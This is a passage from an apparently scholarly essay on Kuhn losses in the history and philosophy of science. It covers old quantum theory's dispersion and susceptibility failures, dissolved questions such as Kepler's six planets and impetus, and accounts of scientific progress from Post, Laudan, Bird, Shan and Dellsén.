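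From 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld, Debye and Clinton Davisson replaced the springs with Bohr's orbits. Their theory predicted the anomalies at the electrons' orbital frequencies, but Bohr's atoms do not absorb light at those frequencies. In hydrogen, for example, the orbital frequency of an electron in the lowest orbit is 8/3 times the lowest frequency it can absorb. Existing measurements showed that the predicted frequencies were wrong.

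Supporters of the theory tended to ignore the problem, but Bohr objected early on. In 1922 Paul Epstein concluded that the theory's foundations were incorrect. Two years later Hendrik Kramers, building on work by Rudolf Ladenburg and Fritz Reiche, found a formula that once again put the anomalies at the correct frequencies, which were those of jumps between energy levels rather than the orbital frequencies.

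The failure over dispersion influenced research far more than the failure over susceptibility. It gave critics a specific flaw to attack, and the mathematics Kramers used to repair it became the starting point for the 1925 paper in which Heisenberg dropped the orbits. But the dispersion loss lasted longer, about nine years, so having the evidence available did not guarantee a quick recovery.

### What textbooks leave out

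Van Vleck's two books on quantum theory partly support Kuhn's view that textbooks hide losses. The first (1926) does not mention the problem with susceptibility, which nobody had yet resolved. It does highlight the problem with dispersion, which Kramers had resolved by the method the book teaches. The second (1932) devotes a chapter to the old theory's failures over susceptibility, which by then helped make the case for quantum mechanics.

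Midwinter and Janssen reasonably conclude that Kuhn was wrong to say textbooks inevitably disguise revolutions. But physicists had already repaired both losses that Van Vleck described. Two books by one author are not much evidence, but they suggest that textbooks are a better place to look for repaired losses than for current ones.

Even the 1932 account is a little misleading, because it suggests that experiments had exposed the old theory's mistakes while physicists still believed it. Van Vleck ridiculed the theory for implying that a weak magnetic field would greatly change a gas's response to an electric field. But Pauling derived this false prediction only after quantum mechanics had arrived, in *The influence of a magnetic field on the dielectric constant*. Late in life Van Vleck began a second edition, which he never finished, and cut the chapter on the old theory to four typewritten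 pages because it now had only historical value.

Kuhn had an unusually good chance to learn about this loss, because Van Vleck had supervised his doctorate in physics and told him in a 1963 interview about the "wonderful nonsense" the old theory had produced. As far as Midwinter and Janssen know, Kuhn never used the loss as an example.

### Experiments that people forgot

Sometimes a field forgets an observation rather than an explanation. Hasok Chang, the philosopher who defends phlogiston's merits, describes one such case in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Schoolchildren learn that pure water boils at 100 °C at normal pressure. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc found that water could get much hotter before it boiled if he first removed the dissolved air, and Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that water boils at a higher temperature in glass vessels than in metal ones.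 Chang repeated such experiments and saw the boiling temperature vary.

These results became easy to forget once thermometer makers could calibrate their instruments without relying on the water's temperature. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended putting the thermometer in the steam, whose temperature is much steadier than the water's. Engineers who study boiling still need to know how the water behaves, so under the third check the question moved to their specialty and was not lost.

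Chang has also drawn attention to an experiment on the apparent radiation of cold. Around 1790 Marc-Auguste Pictet of Geneva set two curved metal mirrors facing each other, with a thermometer at the focus of one and a flask of snow at the focus of the other. The thermometer's reading fell. Count Rumford believed that the snow was sending out cold. Pierre Prevost's explanation was that all bodies radiate heat, and the thermometer sends out more than it receives from the snow. Physicists still accept Prevost's explanation, so this is a forgotten demonstration and not a Kuhn loss.

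### What made recovery possible

Physicists needed new tools to recover both of the answers lost under the old quantum theory, and they had developed many of these tools for other purposes. Mensing and Dennison were trying to explain spectra when they worked out how molecules rotate. Kramers and Van Vleck calculated small disturbances with methods that came from astronomy and had survived the changes of theory. The later explanations of metals and gravity also drew on ideas from elsewhere.

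It also helped that physicists in the 1920s still knew the classical formulas, so they could recognise 1/3 when it reappeared in their calculations. The recovery came only 14 years after Debye's formula, and some of the same people worked on the problem before and after the change. After a longer gap, someone has to go back to the old papers, as Chang did for boiling.

Physicists recovered the lost constant without anyone campaigning for it, because it followed from rules they had adopted for other reasons. A lost answer can return this way when the new theory implies it and someone does the calculation. A question that researchers have stopped asking can't return this way, because a better theory can imply the answer for years without anyone looking for it.

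## Telling a lost question from a dissolved or moved one

A field may be right to stop asking a question. The third of the five checks concerns its grounds for stopping and has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Evidence for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The new framework contains an accepted answer | How a planet's speed changes along its orbit |
| Moved | People in another specialty still work on it | How water behaves as it boils |
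| Dissolved | Someone showed that it assumed something false or empty | Why there are exactly six planets |
| Lost | None of the above, though the field once worked on it | What causes gravity |

A question is lost only if it has not been answered, taken over by another specialty, or dissolved, so it is best to check for those three outcomes first, in that order. The first two can mostly be checked by searching.

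Dissolution is harder to establish. A question presupposes a statement if every direct answer to it implies that statement. "When did Napoleon reach Moscow?" presupposes that he did. The first step in testing a claim of dissolution is to identify what the question presupposes and find out who showed it to be false, and how. The second is to try to repair the question with as small a change as possible. If the repaired question is still a good one, the field has discarded only a badly worded version.

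### Why are there exactly six planets?

Ptolemy's astronomy had seven planets, including the sun and the moon. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, made the Earth a planet and left the moon circling it, which reduced the number to six. According to *Kepler's rejection of numerology* (2010), Copernicus's follower Rheticus felt he had to defend the new number, and in 1540 he argued that six was sacred and perfect.

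Johannes Kepler wanted a better reason. The *Lecture Notes* on Kepler from Hobart and William Smith Colleges quote him as looking for the causes of "the number, distances, and motions of the heavenly bodies". His answer of 1596 used the regular solids, such as the cube, which have identical faces and identical corners. Geometry allows exactly five. Nesting six spheres inside one another, with one solid in each gap, gives both the number of planets and their spacing.

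Some of the gaps fit well. A sphere drawn around a tetrahedron is 3 times as wide as the largest sphere that fits inside it, and Jupiter's least distance from the sun is about 2.97 times Mars's greatest. The gaps on either side of the Earth fit less well, because the solids there require a ratio of 1.26 and the modern figures are about 1.36 and 1.35.

Kepler's question of why there are exactly six planets presupposed a number that William Herschel showed to be wrong in 1781, when he discovered Uranus. The question could be repaired by asking why there are seven, or eight after the discovery of Neptune in 1846. But the repaired question also fails, because it assumes that some general principle fixes the number. Kepler says in his preface, quoted by the Mathematical Association of America, that God used the five regular solids to fix it. Astronomers now think the number depends on how the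 gas and dust around a young star happened to collect. They have found thousands of planets around other stars, some of which have one known planet and others seven or eight.

Kepler's question about the number of planets is dissolved, while he and Newton answered much of his question about how the planets move. Astronomers now routinely study the broader question of how planetary systems form.

Some physicists want to treat the constants of nature in the same way, as results of history that could have been different. A book review on Fourmilab points out that this makes sense only if there are many universes with different constants. Astronomers have observed other planetary systems, but nobody has observed another universe, so the question of why the constants have their values is not dissolved.

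### What keeps a thrown stone moving?

Aristotle held that nothing moves without an external mover touching it, as Menn (1990) explains. He therefore had to explain why a thrown stone keeps moving after it leaves the hand. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, reports Aristotle's answer that the hand also sets the air in motion, and successive parts of the air push the stone along.

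The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan collected evidence against the idea that air keeps a thrown stone moving, in a text translated as *John Buridan and the Theory of Impetus*. A spinning top keeps turning without leaving its place, so no air can rush in behind it. A ship keeps going when haulers stop pulling it, but a sailor on deck feels air only from the front, and straw in the cargo bends backwards. If air carried things along, we could throw a feather further than a stone. Buridan concluded that the thrower gives the stone an "impetus", which increases with the stone's speed and the amount of matter in it, and that air resistance and the stone's weight gradually use this impetus up.

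Buridan's theory was a better answer to the same question. He still believed that "every motion arises from a motor being present", and had only moved the motor from the air into the stone.

The assumption that steady motion needs a mover failed in the seventeenth century. Galileo noticed that a ball speeds up as it rolls down a slope and slows down as it rolls up one, so on a level surface it should do neither. He also argued that people below deck on a smoothly moving ship cannot tell whether it is moving. If steady motion needed a mover and rest did not, a stone lying in the cabin would need a mover according to people on shore but not according to the passengers. Descartes and Newton generalized this into the principle that a moving body left to itself keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed.

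Only the question of what keeps a stone moving is dissolved. The repaired question is what changes the stone's motion, which physicists can answer with gravity and air resistance. It is still reasonable to ask why bodies have inertia at all.

### Pseudo-problems and false presuppositions

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted to clear science of meaningless talk, argued that many traditional questions are pseudo-problems. In a 1932 article, he wrote that a string of words can look like a statement without being one, either because it includes a meaningless word or because it combines meaningful words in a way that makes no sense, as in "Caesar is a prime number".

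In 1950 Carnap added a distinction between internal and external questions. A question is internal if a framework has rules for answering it. For example, arithmetic has rules for working out whether there is a prime number above a hundred. Whether numbers really exist is an external question. Carnap thought it had no true or false answer, and that people could only decide whether the framework was useful enough to adopt.

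These tools don't help much in recognising a lost question. "There are exactly six planets" is meaningful but false, so Kepler's question was not nonsense. When a field gives up a framework, the good internal questions disappear along with the bad ones, so although Carnap's distinction can explain why people stopped asking a question, we can't use it to judge whether they should have stopped.

Grünbaum (1989), in *The Pseudo-Problem of Creation in Physical Cosmology*, instead rejects questions that rest on false presuppositions. He compares some questions about the origin of the universe to asking a man when he stopped beating his wife. We can fairly accuse the man of evading the question only if we have evidence that he beat her.

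One of Grünbaum's examples is the steady-state theory, a largely abandoned rival to the big bang theory in which new hydrogen keeps appearing as the universe expands, so that the density of matter stays the same. Critics asked what caused the hydrogen to appear. Grünbaum replies that they assumed matter left to itself keeps a constant quantity, whereas in this theory it keeps a constant density. Scientists need evidence to decide which is right, just as they did to decide whether steady motion needs a mover.

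Grünbaum says something similar about what happened before the big bang. In one version of the theory there is a first instant, t = 0, so asking what came before it presupposes times that the theory denies. This is a good argument, but it depends on that version being true. He accepts that the question would be legitimate if someone gave reasons for believing in earlier times. In a reply, *The Origin and Creation of the Universe* (1992), the philosopher William Lane Craig denies that Grünbaum has shown creation to be a pseudo-problem.

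### Is there a standard outside every paradigm?

Kuhn objected to the idea that the search for gravity's cause had been illegitimate all along. "There are no external standards to permit a judgment of that sort," he wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. If this is true of every question, supporters of a winning theory may be using "dissolved" for questions they have simply lost.

The six planets are a good counterexample. Kepler claimed that there were exactly six, and anyone who accepted his way of counting could see that Uranus made seven, without using a standard from outside his framework. Kuhn could fairly reply that the way of counting matters. When Kepler heard in 1610 that Galileo had found four new "planets", he concluded that they must be moons, because his five solids left no room for more planets. That kept the count at six. But Uranus orbits the sun, so it could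 not be classified as a moon.

Kuhn's objection is stronger in the case of the thrown stone, because Aristotle and Newton disagreed about what needs explaining. No single observation forced an Aristotelian to stop believing that motion needs a mover. Still, both sides could watch ships and rolling balls, and both wanted to predict where things would go. Newton's mechanics predicted this far better, without assuming a mover. Although this comparison isn't made from a standpoint outside both frameworks, it is enough to justify dropping the question of what keeps the stone moving.

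Kuhn is therefore right that there is no general test of legitimacy, but we can show that a particular presupposition is false without one. His objection does hold for gravity, where nobody had shown the presupposition to be false.

### The ether as several questions

Physicists never had a satisfactory mechanical model of the ether, so they lost no answer when they gave up the ether. Dividing the question into parts helps show what happened to it.

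One part was what mechanical medium carries light, which presupposes that there is one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two paths at right angles, and recombined them to form a pattern of stripes. If the Earth moves through an ether at speed v, turning the apparatus should shift the stripes by

2Lv²/(λc²)

of a stripe, where L is the length of each path, λ the wavelength of the light and c its speed. With L = 11 metres, v = 30 kilometres per second and λ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, the shift should be 0.4. They found less than a twentieth of that.

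The experiment did not prove that there was no ether, because Hendrik Lorentz could still keep it by supposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move through it. But nobody could detect the state of rest of Lorentz's ether, and in 1905 Einstein showed that physics could do without the ether. This dissolution is weaker than that of the question about the six planets, because physicists showed the assumption to be unnecessary rather than false.

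Another part of the question was what carries light's energy and momentum from a lamp to the eye. *To What Physics Corresponds* notes that physicists had thought the ether did this, and were unsure how to state the conservation laws for light without it. Saunders thinks relativity settled the matter. Physicists now say the electromagnetic field itself carries both, so they have answered this part.

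Kuhn was more interested in what Maxwell called electric displacement. In modern notation it is

D = ε₀E + P,

where E is the electric field, ε₀ is a constant, and P comes from charges that shift inside a material. In empty space P is zero, but ε₀E remains, although no charges are there to shift. Kuhn observed that physicists had stopped finding it unscientific to talk of displacement without saying what moved, and he thought we might someday find out. Most physicists would now say that nothing moves and that the name is left over from the mechanical picture. But whether empty space has a structure of its own is still a live question in quantum field theory and in research on gravity, so that part has moved.

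### Questions that will not translate

In his later work, Kuhn gave two further reasons why questions disappear, the first of which concerns classification. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, limits incommensurability to small groups of words that sort things into kinds, such as "planet" or "gold". Two kinds cannot share members unless one contains the other, as "mammal" contains "dog". Ptolemy's planets include the sun and moon but not the Earth, while Copernicus's include the Earth but not the sun or moon. The two kinds overlap without either containing the other, so a Copernican cannot add Ptolemy's word to his own vocabulary. A historian can learn both vocabularies, but some statements in one have no equivalent in the other and cannot be true or false there.

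An old question that seems dissolved may have been broader than it looks in translation. Kuhn points out in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that the word we translate as "motion" in Aristotle covers every change from one state to another, including the growth of an acorn into an oak. Newton's first law dissolves the question of what keeps a stone moving, but not the question of what keeps an acorn growing, which biologists still study.

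Kuhn also says there that Aristotelians took the thrown stone as their model of forced motion and the spinning top as an example of motion without force. Buridan is a partial exception, since he thought a top needed a mover as much as a stone did. People who share a vocabulary can evidently disagree about how to apply it.

Philosophers disagree about how much Kuhn's view of incommensurability changed. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), by Howard Sankey, concludes that the later account has little in common with the original. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that Kuhn always meant something local.

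Mizrahi, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, doubts that there is a good argument for the later account either. A word can refer to different things in two vocabularies without making the vocabularies incompatible. "Kid" means a young goat to a zoologist and a child to most other people, and this confuses nobody. The example is not very convincing, because "kid" just has two meanings, whereas Ptolemy and Copernicus offered rival classifications of the same bodies.

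Mizrahi's other argument is better. A few chosen episodes cannot show that scientific revolutions in general are like this, and some episodes look different. William Harvey, who discovered the circulation of the blood, looked without success for the small channels between arteries and veins that Galen's older theory required. After Harvey's death, Marcello Malpighi saw such channels in the lungs of frogs through a microscope, and the old idea became part of the new theory without any problem of translation.

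The lost questions in physics and chemistry support Mizrahi on this point. Anyone can ask in modern English what causes gravity or why metals are alike, so failures of translation probably explain few losses. Training may explain more, because a student can understand an old question without knowing how to research it. In *Kuhn, Pedagogy, and Practice*, Patton replies to Mizrahi that Kuhn mainly wanted to explain how scientists work, and that their education is a key part of his account.

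### Questions that move

Kuhn's other reason is specialisation. He came to think that revolutions resemble the formation of new species, because a science usually has more specialties afterwards than before. Some split off from a parent field, and others, such as physical chemistry and molecular biology, form where two fields overlap. Politi uses the discovery of the structure of DNA to argue that joining a new specialty is still a revolution for the scientists who do it. McDowell warns against equating this branching with incommensurability.

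When a field branches, a question can move to a new specialty without being lost. Someone in the specialty has to be working on the question, and an answer to it has to count as an answer to the old one. A suitable name for the specialty is not enough. Research on boiling meets both conditions, because engineers study how the surface of a vessel affects boiling, which is part of what the early experimenters wanted to know.

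### Signs of a false dissolution

The people who dropped a question have a reason to call it dissolved, since losing a bad question is no cause for regret. Several signs suggest that they are wrong.

- Nobody can say which assumption was false or who showed it. This was the case with the cause of gravity and the likeness of metals.
- The argument defeats one answer, and people take it to defeat the question. Buridan's straw was good evidence against Aristotle's moving air, but none at all against the need for a mover.
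- A small repair brings the question back. Grünbaum mentions that Louis Pasteur's work led people to deny that life could arise from lifeless matter. That work applied to air containing oxygen. Alexander Oparin and Harold Urey later proposed that life could have arisen in a different atmosphere over a much longer time.
- The argument assumes the theory that won. Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables relied on a rule about averages that a rival theory had no need to obey.
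- People conclude from "we cannot find out" that there is nothing to find out. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to read the sun's composition from its light.
- The verdict covers more than the argument does. Kuhn says that after Copernicus, Descartes and Huygens could see that the Earth's motion was "a question with no content for science". But in 1851 Léon Foucault hung a long pendulum in Paris, and its direction of swing slowly turned as the Earth rotated beneath it. Passengers below deck cannot detect steady motion in a straight line, but they can detect rotation.

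## Weighing losses against gains

A field that loses a question or an answer may still have been right to change its theories, because it may have gained far more than it lost. Most philosophers who compare losses with gains look for a measure of progress. Heinz Post, whose 1971 article named Kuhn losses, thought there was almost nothing to weigh, because he could find only one real loss in three hundred years of physics and chemistry.

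### Post's claim that nothing is lost

According to Post's General Correspondence Principle, an acceptable new theory must turn into the old one under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the old one well. Hartmann gives the principle in symbols. Let S be the old theory and S* its well-confirmed part. Let L be the new theory, L|Q the new theory restricted by some condition Q, and T a translation from the new vocabulary into the old. Then

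S* = T(L|Q).

Kinetic energy is a simple example. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m₀ moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½m₀v². In special relativity it has

½m₀v²(1 + ¾v²/c² + …),

where c is the speed of light. Here Q is the condition that v is much smaller than c. The Earth moves around the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and at that speed the correction is less than one part in a hundred million.

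The thesis of zero Kuhn losses goes with this principle. If L* is the well-confirmed part of the new theory, the thesis is that

S* = S* ∩ L*,

where ∩ picks out what the two have in common. In other words, everything well confirmed in the old theory is also well confirmed in the new one. One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table. Quantum mechanics changed what chemists think an atom is, but it left the order of the elements alone. Post concluded that revolutions change the higher and less well-tested levels of a theory and leave the lower ones in place.

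Post also used the principle as a rule for choosing theories, and said that theories which break it belong in the "wastepaper basket". He was prepared to apply the rule even to quantum mechanics, the one exception he saw to the principle. The old quantum theory shows why this is a bad rule. It put anomalous dispersion at the wrong frequencies, so anyone who followed the rule in 1915 would have thrown out the theory that Kramers and Heisenberg turned into quantum mechanics. The case also counts against the zero-loss thesis, at least for the nine years before Kramers repaired the mistake. Post could reply that the old quantum theory was a stopgap and not a true successor, but physicists choosing a theory cannot be sure which will turn out to be stopgaps.

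Hartmann notes that Post neglects the losing side's perspective, and also reports the philosopher Hans Radder's objection that some equations have no classical counterpart. In relativity, a body at rest has energy E = m₀c². This equation stays the same however slowly the body moves, and nothing in Newton's mechanics corresponds to it. Votsis gives a good answer in *Structural Realism*, which is that Post's principle requires every successful part of the old theory to have a counterpart in the new one, but not the reverse. Rest energy is a gain, so it cannot be evidence of a loss.

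### Does the mathematics survive?

Simon Saunders defends a version of Post's view in *To What Physics Corresponds*. He thinks that what lasts is mathematical structure, and he limits his claim to highly mathematical theories with plenty of evidence behind them. One of his examples is the epicycle. Greek astronomers described a planet's path with a small circle whose centre moves around a larger one. In modern notation, the planet's position at time t is

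c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t),

where the sizes of c₁ and c₂ give the radii of the circles, and ω₁ and ω₂ give their rates of rotation. Each extra circle adds another term. Physicists still use sums of this kind, called Fourier series, to analyse vibrations and signals, so the mathematics outlived the Earth-centred universe.

People can disagree about whether dropping part of a theory is a loss or a gain. Ptolemy used the equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle, to let the planet's speed vary. The American philosopher Larry Laudan cited it as a mechanism that Copernicus failed to preserve. But according to a historian whom Saunders quotes, Copernicus considered getting rid of the equant his greatest achievement, because he believed that heavenly motions had to be uniform.

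Hartmann objects that the losses Saunders sets aside as insignificant are exactly the parts of a theory that fail to survive. If so, Saunders's thesis is true by definition. Saunders can partly defend himself, because he says in advance which theories his thesis covers. But this makes the thesis irrelevant to most of the losses discussed here, such as the phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike, which had no mathematical structure to preserve.

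Votsis offers a more useful test, which is whether the missing part was "operative", meaning responsible for the old theory's success in predicting and explaining. He also distinguishes a wide sense of "Kuhn loss", the loss of an explanation once considered successful, from Post's narrow sense, the loss of one that was well confirmed.

Votsis classes the vortex explanation of the planets' shared direction as a loss only in the wide sense. Nobody ever detected a vortex, and some bodies move against the direction a vortex would carry them, including Halley's comet, Neptune's moon Triton and WASP-17b, a planet of another star. These are good reasons to reject the vortex, but all the planets of our solar system still circle the sun in the same direction, which is what the vortex was meant to explain. Votsis has shown that the old answer was poor, which matters for the second of the five checks,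 but not that Newton's followers had a better one.

The only candidate for a narrow loss that Votsis discusses is Poiseuille's law, which Radder proposed. It gives the rate at which a fluid flows smoothly through a tube as

πr⁴p/(8ηl),

where r is the tube's radius, l its length, p the difference in pressure between its ends and η the fluid's viscosity. If the radius halves, the flow falls to a sixteenth. Radder argued that nobody can derive this law from quantum mechanics. Votsis replies that nobody has lost it either, because medical researchers still use it to calculate blood flow.

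That answers Radder, but it forces Votsis to amend his thesis. He now allows an old result to survive without a connection to the new theory, and says that "approximately all" operative structures survive. He also admits that scientists can drop a true idea for a long time. People in antiquity thought heat was the motion of particles, and on his account the idea then vanished until the sixteenth century.

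The remaining thesis is that mature mathematical sciences seldom lose well-confirmed results. This modest claim is probably correct and close to Kuhn's later view, but it gives no reason to doubt claims that a field has dropped an unanswered question or a qualitative explanation.

### Counting solved problems

Kuhn's two conditions for adopting a new paradigm are that it seems to solve an important outstanding problem and that it promises to keep most of the old paradigm's problem-solving ability. These conditions don't specify how much loss is too much. Kuhn thought that counting the problems each paradigm solves couldn't settle this either, because rival paradigms never completely share the same problems, the same world in which to work on them and the same standards for solving them.

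Laudan tried to do the weighing anyway in his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*. Shan (2022), in *Philosophical Analyses of Scientific Progress*, quotes his view that the growth of knowledge "can be progressive even when we lose the capacity to solve certain problems". According to Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, Laudan measured a theory's effectiveness in roughly this way:

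effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalies − conceptual problems,

with each item weighted by its importance. An empirical problem is about the world, such as why heavy bodies fall. A conceptual problem is a fault in the theory itself, for instance that it is vague, contradicts itself or fits badly with another well-founded theory. An anomaly, in Laudan's unusual sense, is an empirical problem that the theory has not solved but a rival has.

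Oddly, under this definition of an anomaly, a lost answer always counts against the new theory, because the old theory is a rival that had solved the problem, but a lost question doesn't count if nobody had answered it. On Laudan's measure, giving up the vortex explanation of why the planets orbit in the same direction would therefore count against Newton's followers, but physicists could stop asking why one radium atom decays before another without it counting against them.

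Laudan counts a problem as solved if the theory entails at least an approximate statement of it, whether or not the theory is true, so the phlogiston answer can count as fully solving its problem. He adds that the standards for an adequate solution change over time. The result therefore depends on when we count, which is another reason to judge an old answer by both the standards of its own day and ours.

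Laudan's rules for weighting problems are sensible but incomplete. A problem is important if some theory has already solved it, if it was an anomaly for an earlier theory, or if it concerns basic processes to which others reduce. If any solution to one problem would also solve another, the first is more general and matters more. An anomaly becomes more serious as the gap between prediction and measurement grows, and the longer it goes unsolved. These rules can help rank problems, but they don't give numerical weights.

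An example shows how much the comparison depends on the numbers. Suppose the old theory solves problems A, B, C and D, the new one solves C, D, E, F and G, and neither has any conceptual problems. The new theory has lost the answers to A and B.

| Way of counting | Solved, old | Solved, new | Solved minus anomalies, old | Solved minus anomalies, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem counts once | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
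| A counts three times | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A becomes three problems | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A and E each become three problems | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

With equal weights, the new theory leads by 5 to 4. If A counts twice, they tie, and if it counts three times, the old theory leads by 6 to 5. Subtracting anomalies doubles the lead but never changes the winner, because each problem that only one theory solves counts equally for that theory and against its rival. This would not always hold if a problem had a different weight as an anomaly than as a solved problem, which Laudan's rules allow.

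We can get the same reversal by dividing the questions differently and keeping the weights unchanged. Let A be the question of why metals are alike. A phlogiston chemist could divide it into three questions: why metals shine, why they bend without breaking, and why they lose both properties when roasted. This puts the old theory ahead by 6 to 5. A supporter of the new theory can then divide E into three, which puts the new theory ahead by 7 to 6.

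There is no obvious way to find out how many problems there really are. Before Newton, the fall of a stone and the orbit of the moon looked like two problems, and his law of gravity made them one. If we count them as one, we give Newton less credit for uniting them, although this was among the best things his theory did.

If the new theory solves everything the old one did and more, it wins however we weight or divide the problems. We need to weigh the problems only if the new theory has lost something, which probably explains much of the appeal of Post's thesis. When there is a loss, saying how important it would have to be to change the verdict is more informative than giving a total. In the example, the new theory is better unless A matters more than twice as much as each of the other problems, and people can use evidence from the case to argue about whether it does.

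### Who sets the weights?

The philosopher Gerald Doppelt, who defended Kuhn in a 1978 article, argued that the weights depend on the paradigm. He accepted that rival scientists can understand each other and that they share many problems and observations. But a paradigm includes a view of which problems a good theory has to solve, so scientists on each side give more weight to the problems their own theory handles well. Each side can therefore conclude that its own theory is ahead without making an error in the comparison.

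Laudan's rule about basic processes has the same difficulty. The mechanical philosophers considered contact basic and saw a serious gap in Newton's account of gravity, while Cotes's followers considered gravity itself basic and saw none.

Doppelt's argument does not show that the weights are arbitrary. Supporters of the vortex theory also wanted to predict the positions of the planets, and Newton's theory did this much better by their standards as well as his. People outside the dispute also had reasons to care about some problems, as navigators did about the moon's motion. The argument is much more convincing for qualitative explanations, where the two sides often disagree about whether there is anything to explain. Most Kuhn losses seem to be of this kind, so counting losses against gains is least reliable for the cases where we would most like to use it.

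Moser raises a related objection, that Laudan's definition of rationality is circular. Laudan defines rational choices in science as those that increase progress, and progress as solving more problems. But deciding which problems a theory has adequately solved requires standards of rational adequacy. Laudan might reply that we only need to know which solutions scientists accepted at the time, which is a matter of historical fact. That would break the circle, but the count of solved problems would then depend on the standards of the time, which was Doppelt's worry.

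Moser also complains that Laudan's measure rewards makeshift repairs. A scientist could raise the score by adding a narrow hypothesis for each awkward fact. In the same way, a new theory could offset a lost answer in the score by adding an assumption that explains nothing else.

### Knowledge instead of solved problems

Laudan's decision to leave out truth was controversial from the start. Noretta Koertge titled an early response *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*. The philosopher of science Alexander Bird later attacked the decision with a thought experiment, which Shan describes in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*. Suppose scientists accept a false theory and spend years deriving solutions from it. By Laudan's measure, they make steady progress. If they then replace it with a true theory that has so far solved fewer problems because nobody has had time to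 develop it, science has gone backwards by the same measure.

Bird considers this absurd, and most people would probably agree. Laudan has a partial answer because he separates accepting a theory from pursuing it. He says it is always rational to pursue the line of research that is improving fastest, even if it is not yet good enough to accept. So scientists could reasonably work on the true theory from the first day. But this is about what scientists should do, and Bird's objection is about whether the change was progress.

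Bird (2007) argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* that progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Since nobody can know something false, giving up a false answer does not reduce that knowledge. On this view, chemists lost no knowledge when they abandoned the claim that all metals contain phlogiston, and Newton's followers lost none when they abandoned vortices. Scientists would go backwards only if they gave up something true that they had good reason to believe.

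This usefully corrects Laudan, who gives too much credit to bad answers, but it doesn't account for every loss. If a field stops asking a good question it had never answered, its stock of knowledge stays the same, even though its members may have given up the chance to learn something important. We also usually need hindsight to apply Bird's test. A chemist in 1790 could not simply check whether phlogiston existed before deciding what chemistry would lose by abandoning it.

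### Usefulness

Yafeng Shan thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to solutions and too little to defining problems. On his account, science progresses when scientists propose more useful problems together with ways of solving them. A way of defining and solving problems is useful if others can repeat it and it gives them a reliable basis for solving further problems and raising new ones in several fields.

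Shan's main example is the study of heredity. In 1868 Darwin listed five problems, including how a trait of a distant ancestor can suddenly reappear, how a parent's use of a limb can affect its offspring, and how an amputated limb can grow back. He tried to explain all of them by proposing that cells throw off tiny particles, called "gemmules", which parents pass on to their offspring. But nobody had a reliable way to test this by experiment. Gregor Mendel had asked a narrower question in 1865, about how pairs of contrasting traits in peas appear over several generations. When biologists took up his work in 1900, they could repeat his method and apply it to many other plants. Shan therefore counts the change from Darwin's approach to Mendel's as progress.

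The study of heredity dropped two of Darwin's problems. Mendel's work did not address how limbs grow back or the effects of using them. Under the third check, we find that the regrowth of limbs moved to developmental biology, where people still study it. The question about use mostly went away because biologists came to reject the idea that offspring inherit such effects in the way Darwin supposed. So the study of heredity lost little. Shan's definition would not have shown this, because it covers what the new approach makes possible and leaves out what happened to the old questions.

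Shan (2022) claims in *The Functional Approach* that his account avoids the difficulty of weighing because usefulness is a matter of quality, not number. This seems too optimistic, because usefulness as he describes it combines four virtues: repeatability, new problems, the promise of solutions, and relevance to several disciplines. A new approach can be better on one and worse on another, and then someone has to decide which matters more. Shan also says that usefulness depends on the community. The biologist W. F. R. Weldon, for instance, resisted Mendel's approach partly because he could not reproduce Mendel's way of separating dominant from recessive traits.

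Shan's account still has an advantage for studying Kuhn losses. If defining a good problem is part of progress, then dropping one can be a loss even when nobody had solved it. Neither Laudan's measure nor Bird's counts such losses. The neglect of Mendel's paper is also a reason not to rely on a field's own opinion. Scientists largely ignored the paper for 35 years, and if they could overlook such a large gain, they could presumably overlook a loss too.

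### Understanding

Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, defines progress on a topic as making information public that helps people understand it better. For him, understanding something means having a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. He distinguishes progress on one topic from overall progress, which he suggests is the sum of the gains and losses on all the topics affected. A field can therefore regress on one topic while progressing overall.

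Dellsén's account describes Kuhn losses naturally, and it covers losses that Bird's leaves out, because it does not require people to be justified in believing a model that improves their understanding. On his account, Pauli and Pauling went backwards when they gave up the classical constant of one third for gases in electric fields, whether or not earlier physicists had known that the classical value was right.

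Dellsén's account also gives a good reason to treat dissolved questions differently from lost ones. On his account, we gain understanding when we realise that one thing does not depend on another. In his example, friction slows an object sliding on a horizontal surface at a rate that does not depend on its mass, and learning this improves our model of how the object moves. Similarly, astronomers understood planetary systems better once they realised that no general principle fixes the number of planets. But physicists who merely stopped asking what caused gravity did not learn anything by doing so.

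The account works less well for the phlogiston explanation of metals. When chemists gave it up, their model became more accurate, because it no longer included a substance that doesn't exist, but also less comprehensive, because it no longer explained why metals are alike. Dellsén's definition doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against comprehensiveness, so it doesn't clearly settle whether this change was progress. Adding up progress over many topics also raises the problem of weights again.

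Dürr and Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress and Modern Cosmology*, use the history of cosmology to argue that progress consists of understanding rather than knowledge. Part of that history concerns the cosmological constant, a term that cosmologists dropped and later took up again. Einstein added it to his equations in 1917 so that they would allow a universe that neither grows nor shrinks. By the early 1930s astronomers had accepted that the universe is expanding, and he no longer needed it. In 1932 he and Willem de Sitter proposed a model that assumed the constant was zero and space was flat. The evidence for either assumption was weak, but the model described the whole universe with only two quantities, its rate of expansion and its average density, which astronomers could in principle measure.

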